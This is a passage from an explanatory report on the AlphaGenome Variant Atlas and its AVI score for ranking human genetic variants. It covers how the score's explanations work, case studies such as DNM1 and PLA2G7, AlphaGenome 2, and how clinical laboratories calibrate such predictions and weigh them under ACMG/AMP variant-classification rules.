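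A more serious problem is that selection barely acts on diseases that begin after people have had children. The *PICALM* variant associated with Alzheimer's disease is common, so by these rules it would count as neutral. AVI is therefore better suited to rare, severe disorders than to common variants from association studies.

### A rank, not a probability

The published AVI score converts z to a rank among all single-letter variants:

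AVI = −10 · log10(share of variants that score at least as high).

A score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10%, 20 in the top 1% and 30 in the top 0.1%. The scores only rank variants, so a score of 20 does not mean a 99% chance that the variant causes disease. The top 1% of the 9 billion possible variants is 90 million, and their scores would be the same whether few or most of them were harmful.

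### Two levels of explanation

The Atlas includes SHAP values that divide each AVI score among its 18 inputs. These values explain the small model that combines the inputs, not AlphaGenome. Finding which DNA letters led to a splicing prediction requires an importance map of AlphaGenome's output.

Suppose the variant lies at a conserved position and AlphaGenome predicts that it creates a splice site. Conservation and splicing are both 1 for this variant and 0 for a typical one. Conservation has a weight of 1, and splicing has a weight of 2 at unconserved positions and 3 at conserved ones, so the score is 1 + 3 = 4. If splicing is added first, it contributes 2 and conservation contributes 2. If conservation is added first, it contributes 1 and splicing contributes 3. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 2.5 for splicing and 1.5 for conservation, so splicing accounts for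 62.5% of the score.

That percentage depends on the model's other inputs. A new splice site can also change the predicted RNA level, which is a separate input and may receive some of the credit. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq can also share credit because both measure accessibility. As with correlated variants in a risk score, the split depends partly on how the method treats correlated inputs.

The second level starts from the splicing prediction itself. Almost all human introns end in the letters AG. Suppose an intron contains TTCGGC, and the variant changes the first G to A, which creates an AG. AlphaGenome's predicted use of a splice site directly after that AG rises from 0 to 0.8. ISM might then give these values for the use of that site:

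| | T | T | C | G→A | G | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise, reference sequence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Largest drop, reference sequence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Largest drop, sequence with the variant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Only the third row shows that the new site depends on both the A and the G, and to a lesser extent on the letters around them. The Atlas has the kind of information in the first two rows, because the team mutated the reference genome. That is usually enough for a variant that destroys a site, but researchers still have to run AlphaGenome on the sequence with the variant if it creates a site, as they did for *TAL1*.

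The SHAP values show why a variant resembles the rare ones in gnomAD, and the importance map shows which letters changed a molecular prediction, but neither explains why a person is ill.

### A false splice site in *DNM1*

The best-tested example is a patient with epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy that also impairs development. Working with GREGoR, a consortium that studies unexplained rare disorders, Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute used AVI to re-rank variants in cases that earlier analyses had not solved. In this patient, it pointed to a variant in *DNM1*, a gene that neurons need to signal one another and that was already strongly linked to the disease.

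Kahn reports that splicing accounted for 69% of the score. AlphaGenome's own predictions indicated that the variant creates a false splice site in a version of the gene found only in the brain, adding 13 amino acids (39 DNA letters) to the protein. This also explained why earlier sequencing of RNA from the patient's blood had been inconclusive, since blood cells barely use that part of the gene.

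The team then tested 796 variants across 265 letters of *DNM1* in five cell lines and measured how often cells used the alternative splice site. The results confirmed the prediction and showed that some nearby variants have similar effects. The patient's variant is now classified as likely pathogenic.

AlphaGenome's splicing score and AVI's splicing attribution both separated the variants that changed splicing from those that didn't with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.943. The identical result for the attribution is reassuring but expected, since the splicing score is the input it describes. SpliceAI and Pangolin, two older networks that predict only splicing, reached 0.940 and 0.939. These differences, measured on one gene, are too small to show that AlphaGenome predicts splicing better. AlphaGenome's advantage was that researchers didn't have to suspect splicing first, because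 AVI lists splicing variants with all the others.

We can't tell from one solved case how often the ranking works, but the team also tested AVI on GREGoR cases that other methods had already solved. AVI placed the known causal variant among a patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD, an established score that combines many annotations. That is a large improvement, but AVI still ranked the causal variant below the top 50 in about 70% of cases.

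### Where the ranking is better, and where it isn't

The team also compared AVI with other scores on ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories record whether they consider a variant harmful. Agentpedia lists the areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Type of single-letter variant | AVI | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| In an intron | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| In coding DNA, protein unchanged | 0.57 | 0.35 |
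| In the untranslated end of the RNA (3′) | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Changes the protein | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| In the untranslated start of the RNA (5′) | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Variants in the top two categories often do harm through splicing, so these categories probably test the same ability as the *DNM1* screen. None of the five categories isolates variants in distant enhancers, where most of this report's motifs lie and where laboratories have confirmed far fewer harmful variants. Switzerland Omics adds that ClinVar isn't fully independent of the scores, because the people who classify its variants often consult population frequencies and conservation, which AVI also uses.

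Saturation genome editing avoids that problem by making the mutations in living cells and measuring their effects. AVI had the highest rank correlation with the measurements in eight of ten such screens that the team had held out. This supports AVI's ranking, but not necessarily AlphaGenome's contribution to it, since AVI also includes AlphaMissense and conservation.

### Rare variants and proteins in the blood

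Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas to look for rare non-coding variants that affect protein levels in the blood. The data covered 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants. A variant with a frequency below 0.1% has too few carriers to test alone. Geneticists therefore group the rare variants in a region and test them together, but most variants in the group do nothing.

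The simplest such test, a burden test, compares people who carry any variant in the group with people who carry none. Suppose a group has m variants with equal numbers of carriers, and k of them have the same effect. The average effect among carriers is proportional to k/m, while its standard error shrinks with the square root of m. The strength of the signal is therefore proportional to

(k / m) · √m = k / √m.

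If 4 variants out of 526 matter, removing the other 522 would make the signal √(526/4) = 11.5 times as strong.

Those numbers come from a region near *PLA2G7*, a gene for a blood protein linked to ageing. The full set of 526 rare variants gave a p-value of 1.10 × 10⁻⁸, which missed the study's threshold. Filtering with JARVIS, an older score for non-coding variants, left 33 variants and a p-value of 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹. Keeping only the top 1% by AVI left four, with a p-value of 1.74 × 10⁻¹³. Carriers of these four had protein levels 1.73 standard deviations lower. The gain was smaller than in the calculation because JARVIS had already removed most of the variants, and because the first two p-values came from ACAT-O, a combination of tests that loses less power when few variants have an effect.

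Across all the proteins, filtering with the Atlas gave 22% more independent associations for groups of rare non-coding variants. After the team adjusted for single variants already known to affect the proteins, 241 groups remained significant, 177 of them from Atlas filters. Hawkes also applied the top-1% filter to body mass index and identified 19 regions.

These results show that the filter keeps variants that matter, but not how those variants act. Switzerland Omics points out that the association with *PLA2G7* doesn't reveal whether a letter change lowers transcription, by how much, in which cell type or through which regulatory element. The same association could appear even if AlphaGenome had predicted the wrong mechanism for all four variants, as long as AVI ranked them highly, and conservation alone might be enough for a high rank. Confirming a mechanism would require introducing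 each variant into suitable cells and measuring the effects AlphaGenome predicted, as the team did for *DNM1*.

### Assessments from other scientists

Much of the praise concerns convenience. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American (*New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*) that his laboratory can now look up results it used to compute. Ewan Birney, who directs the European Bioinformatics Institute, said the institute is working to add AVI to its widely used Variant Effect Predictor. Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute said the Atlas "looks like a great resource". Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research* describes him as not involved in the project, although Google DeepMind's announcement lists him among the people thanked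 for support and feedback.

All the Atlas's molecular predictions come from the first AlphaGenome, so opinions of that model apply to the Atlas too. Peter Koo, one of the developers of the gradient correction described earlier, called the model "an engineering marvel" in an article by Zimmer (2026). In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute praised it as an example of AI speeding up discovery but considered it far from perfect. Another reaction in that collection was that gene expression also depends on a person's environment, which the model has no information about.

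The most detailed criticism comes from Switzerland Omics. Geneticists have long looked up precomputed scores, so the site argues that the Atlas's value depends on whether its molecular predictions are right across the genome. Experiments so far cover selected settings. The site proposes a larger test on variants with unknown effects. Researchers would choose the variants in advance from several predicted mechanisms, put them into relevant cells, and compare the direction, size and cell type of each effect with the prediction. If they also included variants with low scores, they could measure the error rate, which they can't do from a few successful examples.

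Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, told Kahn that AlphaGenome does well on splicing and promoters but can miss effects in enhancers, and that the Atlas is less accurate overall than AlphaFold, the company's model of protein structure. A flat stretch in the Atlas is therefore weaker evidence that a variant is harmless in an enhancer than near a splice site.

### AlphaGenome 2: the same DNA in different cells

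Enhancers are difficult partly because many work in only a few cell types, and the first AlphaGenome was trained mainly on data from cell lines and from tissue samples that mix many cell types. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's successor to it in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. The first model has a fixed list of outputs, one for each experiment it was trained on. AlphaGenome 2 takes a second input along with the DNA, a list of numbers that represents a tissue, cell type or cell state. These numbers adjust how the network processes the sequence from its earliest layers onward.

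The numbers can come from a catalogue of known cell types or from RNA measurements of single cells. The RNA measurements let the model make predictions for cell states that were not in its training data. For this, the team added 3,977 accessibility and expression datasets from single-cell studies, and used RNA profiles from 107 million human cells in the last stage of training. As with the first AlphaGenome, they distilled several models into one.

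The main test used cell-type-specific eQTLs from single-cell studies. At 90% precision, AlphaGenome 2 roughly doubled the recall of causal variants compared with a fine-tuned version of the first model and with specialised models. If an older model found 100 causal variants along with 11 false ones, the new one would find about 200 along with 22 false ones, but most causal variants could still go undetected. Gayoso and colleagues also report the best results so far on linking enhancers to their genes, a task on which the first model underestimated distant effects.

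The second input lets a researcher keep the DNA fixed, change only the cell type, and subtract one importance map from the other to see which letters matter in neurons but not in liver cells. However, a map over DNA letters leaves out whatever the cell-type input contributes. If a variant lowers the amount of a transcription factor, and this affects hundreds of other genes, the cell-type input would have to change too. Mutating the DNA doesn't change that input.

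Gayoso and colleagues used AlphaGenome 2 to score about 7 million common and trait-associated variants across hundreds of human cell types. That is less than 0.1% of the 9 billion variants in the Atlas, whose scores still come from the first AlphaGenome.

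## What clinical use requires of an explanation

AVI's ranking led researchers to the *DNM1* variant, but a high rank is not enough for a diagnosis. Clinical laboratories combine several kinds of evidence under published rules, which usually give little weight to a computer prediction and have no criterion for its explanation. In the clinic, an explanation is useful mainly when it helps a laboratory find stronger evidence or notice that the prediction is wrong.

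### How laboratories classify a variant

*Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rules that most laboratories use. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued them jointly with another US professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The rules apply to diseases that variants in a single gene can cause. They sort variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign.

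"Likely" means more than 90% certain, a figure Richards and colleagues admit is arbitrary. This leaves a wide uncertain class. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running from a 10% to a 90% probability that the variant causes disease.

The rules contain 28 criteria, according to *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?*, which also cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories used the five classes. Each criterion has a code that starts with P for pathogenic or B for benign, followed by a letter for its strength. Four of them cover predictions and experiments:

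| Code | Evidence | Usual strength |
|---|---|---|
| PP3 | Several lines of computational evidence suggest harm | Supporting |
| BP4 | Several lines of computational evidence suggest no effect | Supporting |
| PS3 | A well-established experiment shows a damaging effect | Strong |
| BS3 | A well-established experiment shows no damaging effect | Strong |

A laboratory can raise or lower a criterion's strength if the evidence is unusually good or poor. One strong and two supporting criteria are enough for "likely pathogenic" if no evidence suggests the variant is benign. A variant that meets only PP3 remains in the uncertain class.

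### Non-coding variants

Many of the criteria assume that the variant lies in protein-coding DNA. *Recommendations for clinical interpretation of variants found in non-coding regions* (Ellingford, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) adapts them for the rest of the genome. A panel of nine scientists drafted the advice, and other variant scientists tested it on 30 variants.

Before applying any criteria, a laboratory should check that the regulatory element has an established connection to a gene, and that the gene has an established connection to the patient's condition. If either connection is missing, Ellingford and colleagues recommend treating the variant as a research finding and not reporting it. An importance map can't establish the connection between the element and the gene, which requires experiments such as silencing the element and measuring the gene's expression.

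They also urge "extreme caution" with any predictor that covers the whole genome. Developers have few known harmful non-coding variants to train on, and most of those lie close to coding DNA in a small number of genes. Nobody knows how well such predictors work elsewhere.

Experimental evidence counts for more, but it must also meet conditions. A reporter assay can satisfy PS3 if the laboratory has validated it properly. A negative result is harder to use. Ellingford and colleagues advise against applying BS3 when an assay measures only one outcome and the variant could act in several ways. For example, an assay of transcription would miss a variant that reduces how much protein cells make from each RNA copy.

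### From a score to a probability

Calibration measures how strongly a model's score should change someone's belief that a variant is harmful. It relies on variants already known to be harmful or harmless. The likelihood ratio for a range of scores is the fraction of harmful variants that score in that range divided by the fraction of harmless ones that do. If 26% of harmful variants and 6% of harmless ones fall in the range, the ratio is 26/6 = 4.33.

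Bayes' rule then updates the odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a variant has a 10% chance of being harmful before anyone looks at the score. The odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111. Multiplying by 4.33 gives odds of 0.481, or a probability of 0.481/1.481, about 32%. The score has roughly tripled the probability, but the variant is still of uncertain significance.

A later Bayesian version of the rules assigns a ratio to each strength of evidence and also uses points, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.08.

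| Strength | Points | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% |

Six points bring the probability to 90%, the threshold for "likely pathogenic". Most participants at a 2013 workshop on the draft rules wanted a points system, but Richards and colleagues rejected it because they thought it implied more precise knowledge than anyone had.

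A hypothetical case from the 2022 recommendations shows how little a prediction may contribute to a variant's classification. A patient without irises has a new mutation in an enhancer of the gene *PAX6*. Three genome-wide scores suggest that the mutation is harmful, and together they count as PP3, which adds one point. The variant gets four points for being new, two for a reporter experiment, and one each for its rarity and the patient's distinctive symptoms. The total of nine makes it likely pathogenic, but it would have the same classification with the eight points that remain without the prediction.

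Geneticists have calibrated predictors of protein changes against ClinVar, but they have far fewer known variants in enhancers to calibrate against. Ellingford and colleagues found that only 1 in 294 of ClinVar's high-confidence pathogenic variants lay in untranslated regions or within 2,000 letters upstream of a gene. *Bioinformatics of germline variant discovery for rare disease diagnostics* reports that the non-coding share of pathogenic variants stayed constant over five years.

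A likelihood ratio estimated from few variants is very uncertain. Suppose a laboratory has 20 harmful enhancer variants and five of them score in the chosen range, compared with 6% of a large set of harmless ones. The estimated ratio is 4.2. With only 20 harmful variants, the true share in that range could plausibly be from 9% to 49%, so the ratio could be from 1.4 to 8.2. A 10% prior probability that a variant is harmful would then rise to between 14% and 48%.

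### Can one cut-off work for AlphaGenome?

A ratio is useful for new variants only if a score means the same for them as for the variants used to calculate the ratio. In 2025, someone on AlphaGenome's user forum asked for a cut-off, and a team member replied that they had none to recommend and that calibration might differ between types of variant and prediction. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a July preprint, quotes this reply and tests whether one cut-off could work. Its sole author reports no outside funding and no affiliation with Google DeepMind.

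The author compared AlphaGenome's predictions with Kircher and colleagues' saturation mutagenesis measurements of 20,549 single-letter variants in 15 promoters and enhancers. For each variant, AlphaGenome predicted the change in the target gene's expression, and the author kept the largest change among about 400 outputs. For each promoter or enhancer, the author divided the spread of the predicted effects by the spread of the measured ones. This ratio would be 1 if the two scales matched.

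| Distance from the start of the gene | Elements | Predicted spread / measured spread | Median correlation within an element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 letters | 8 | 0.58 to 5.79, median 2.26 | 0.4 |
| 9,700 to 10,000 letters | 2 | 0.41 and 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Over 10,000 letters | 5 | 0.03 to 0.75, median 0.10 | 0.1 |

A raw score of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable in the *HBB* promoter, where the predictions have a spread of 0.69, but in the *SORT1* enhancer it would be more than 12 times the spread. Ranking all the variants together by absolute score gave an AUROC of about 0.56 for finding those with a measurable effect, barely better than guessing.

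The data don't establish the preprint's conclusion that AlphaGenome's scale is wrong. A reporter assay puts an enhancer right next to a test gene, while AlphaGenome predicts the expression of the real gene, which may have many other enhancers. Suppose a distant enhancer supplies 10% of a gene's expression and a variant halves its activity. The reporter's output might fall by 50%, but the gene's expression would fall by only 5%. On the logarithmic scale that AlphaGenome uses, a perfect prediction would be about 0.07 times the reporter result, close to the median of 0.10 for the most distant elements. The preprint lists the difference between reporter assays and natural genes as a limitation.

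Differences in scale between elements also can't explain most of the poor ranking. Rescaling the scores within each element raised the AUROC only from 0.56 to 0.59, and that gain could easily be due to chance. The larger problem is that the predictions correlated weakly with the measurements even within most elements. They did better in some promoters. For the best-known cancer mutation in the *TERT* promoter, which had the largest measured effect of 777 variants, AlphaGenome predicted the right direction and ranked it 14th. The preprint treats this rank as a failure, although it is in the top 2%.

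The practical advice still holds despite these objections. A single cut-off on raw expression scores would select mostly promoter variants and miss nearly everything in distant enhancers. Accessibility scores may be easier to calibrate, since their spread fell only about twofold between promoters and positions 100,000 letters away, compared with about 25-fold for expression. Even a perfect prediction of expression wouldn't directly give a probability of disease, because losing a third of a gene's protein output is harmful for only some genes.

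### Why a map doesn't count as a second piece of evidence

Suppose a laboratory has a variant with a high AlphaGenome score, and the importance maps show that the variant destroys an AP-1 site. The score and the maps are not independent evidence, because both come from the same model. If AlphaGenome has wrongly learned that this site matters, both will be wrong. Counting them separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.33, would raise the probability that the variant is pathogenic from 10% to 68%, instead of to 32% if they were counted once.

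The correct calculation is

combined ratio = ratio for the score × ratio for the map among variants with that score.

The second ratio is 1 if the map adds nothing. It could be higher, because the map may show scattered letters more often than a clear motif when a prediction is false, as with many of Enformer's errors in people's genomes. Suppose that among variants with similar scores, 60% of harmful ones and 40% of harmless ones show a clear motif change. Seeing such a change then gives a ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of harm from 32% to 42%. A laboratory would need to measure those percentages on variants with known effects before relying on even this increase.

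Ellingford and colleagues apply the same principle. If software predicts that a variant disrupts a known binding site, the prediction counts towards PP3 but not also towards PM1, the criterion for variants in a critical region or mutation hot spot. Their examples aren't quite consistent about experiments, though. In a cystic fibrosis case, they say that a laboratory using an RNA experiment for PS3 would have to leave out PP3, but in the *PAX6* case they count both the prediction and the reporter experiment. Unlike an attribution map, an experiment is new evidence, but it may make the prediction partly redundant.

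AVI scores also overlap with other evidence, because conservation is one of the model's inputs and its training labels came from frequencies in gnomAD. A laboratory that counted a high AVI score, strong conservation and rarity as three independent findings would overstate the evidence.

### What an explanation can add

An explanation is most useful for choosing an experiment, which a score of 25 alone doesn't help with. If the explanation identifies a new splice site, researchers can sequence the patient's RNA. If it identifies a lost binding site, they can run a reporter assay or edit the sequence in cells. Mighton and colleagues report that 75% to 95% of the uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify are benign or likely benign. Most follow-up work will therefore not find a cause, and choosing variants and tests better would save a lot of effort.

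An explanation can also suggest which tissue to test. In the *DNM1* case, it showed why RNA from blood was uninformative. Ellingford and colleagues count abnormal splicing as strong evidence only when the gene's expression in the sample matches that in the diseased tissue. Blood was good enough in their cystic fibrosis case. Two splicing predictors had missed the variant and a third had flagged it, so neither PP3 nor BP4 applied. RNA from the patient's blood then showed an extra 125-letter segment containing a stop signal, which counted as strong evidence for a diagnosis that a laboratory trusting the two negative predictions would have missed.

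Testing a patient's relatives can provide evidence that no model can. Testing the parents shows whether a variant is new, or whether two variants in a recessive gene came from different parents. Testing other relatives shows whether the variant and the disease occur together in the family. This matters because many harmful variants are unique to one family, and 78% of the more than four million variants in ClinVar were each submitted by only one laboratory. A predicted mechanism can make these tests more informative. If a variant is predicted to create a faulty RNA, the laboratory can look for that RNA in a healthy parent who also carries the variant. Finding as much of it in the parent as in the patient would cast doubt on whether the faulty RNA causes the illness.

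Attribution maps can also expose mistakes. If the highest scores match Tn5's sequence preference, the prediction may reflect the experiment that produced the training data. A simpler mistake is entering the wrong position. In the preprint, AlphaGenome's interface was given the position of the *TERT* mutation from an older version of the human genome, which was off by 115 letters. The interface accepted a reference letter that doesn't occur at that position and returned a score without an error message. A map around the variant would have shown the wrong letters, but automatically checking the reference letter is safer.

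Finally, an explanation gives a clinician something specific to dispute. The *PAX6* enhancer lies inside another gene, *ELP4*, and the splicing predictor SpliceAI gives the variant a score of 0.00. A clinician who knows the proposed mechanism is a lost binding site can see that this score is irrelevant. The clinician can also question the direction of the effect. If the disease comes from too little of a protein but the map shows a broken repressor site, the explanation doesn't fit the patient, because the variant would probably raise expression.

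### The case for accuracy first

Critics of explanations can argue that a prediction doesn't need one to count as evidence. A likelihood ratio of 4.33 is just as informative if nobody understands how the model produced the score. A laboratory with limited money might do better spending it on more variants with known effects rather than on explanations, since this would improve calibration for every patient.

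A plausible explanation can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. If a model wrongly relies on an AP-1 site, its attribution map will highlight that site as clearly as it would for a correct prediction. The 2026 audit found that nearly half of the surveyed papers judged maps by eye, and biologists know many motifs that a map might seem to match. The danger is greatest for variants of uncertain significance, because a plausible molecular explanation makes it easier to mistake one for the cause of an illness. Mighton and colleagues warn that this mistake can lead to inappropriate care.

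A pilot study gives some indication of how variant scientists react to predictions. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues asked curators from 28 sites to classify 30 variants under draft rules, and each variant received 23 to 30 classifications. Two of the protein-changing variants had only prediction data. Using these rules, all 25 curators of the first arrived at "likely pathogenic", but 8% disagreed with that result. All 26 curators of the second arrived at "likely benign", but 42.3% disagreed.

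The variant in the second result reached "likely benign" on a single point, and the curators may have thought that too little. Two other variants that also reached it on a single point, from population data, drew many objections too, so the result doesn't show a general distrust of predictions. The pilot also didn't test explanations. A test would show some curators a score and others a score with a map, include cases in which the model is wrong, and count how often each group accepts the errors.

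The critics are right that calibration should determine how much weight a prediction gets. But a calibrated likelihood ratio is an average over many variants, and it can be badly wrong for a variant unlike those used to calculate it. An explanation can help someone notice this, for instance by showing that a score calibrated on splicing variants depends on an enhancer motif. Good calibration doesn't yet exist for distant enhancers, so using a model to choose the right experiment is more realistic there.

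### The rules in late 2026

The 2015 rules still apply, with later additions such as the UK guidelines from the Association for Clinical Genomic Science (ACGS, 2024). ACMG (2025) says that version 4.0, now in preparation, will keep the five classes and add the points that the earlier group rejected. Laner (2026) lists avoiding double counting among the revision's goals.

ClinGen, a consortium that evaluates the clinical relevance of genes and variants, runs an online calculator for the draft. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) records the start of a third pilot phase on 14 July, about four months later than Biesecker and colleagues had expected. Later that month, ClinGen added another cap on the points from three splicing codes. As of the end of November, the updates included no final release, and ClinGen warns that the calculator is not for clinical use.

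The draft also divides the uncertain class into low, middle and high. This would distinguish our variant, with a 32% probability, from one with an 85% probability, which might warrant an RNA test or a call to the family.

In its notice on the Atlas, Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for any clinical use, and that the Atlas is not a substitute for professional medical advice or diagnosis. Researchers can still use it to find candidates, as in the *DNM1* case, but the evidence for a diagnosis has to meet the laboratory's own standards.

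The classification rules don't require laboratories to explain how a predictor reached its score, but Richards and colleagues recommend that a certified specialist interpret the results. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means. Whether that right applies would depend partly on whether a specialist weighed the evidence or just passed on a score.

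Better explanations won't remove the disadvantage faced by patients from poorly studied populations. Mighton and colleagues note that these patients receive more uncertain results because databases include fewer people of similar ancestry and researchers have done fewer clinical studies of them. A harmless variant that is common in such a population can look rare in gnomAD. AVI learned from those frequencies, so it may share the error, and its SHAP values would divide up the inflated score without showing that it was too high.
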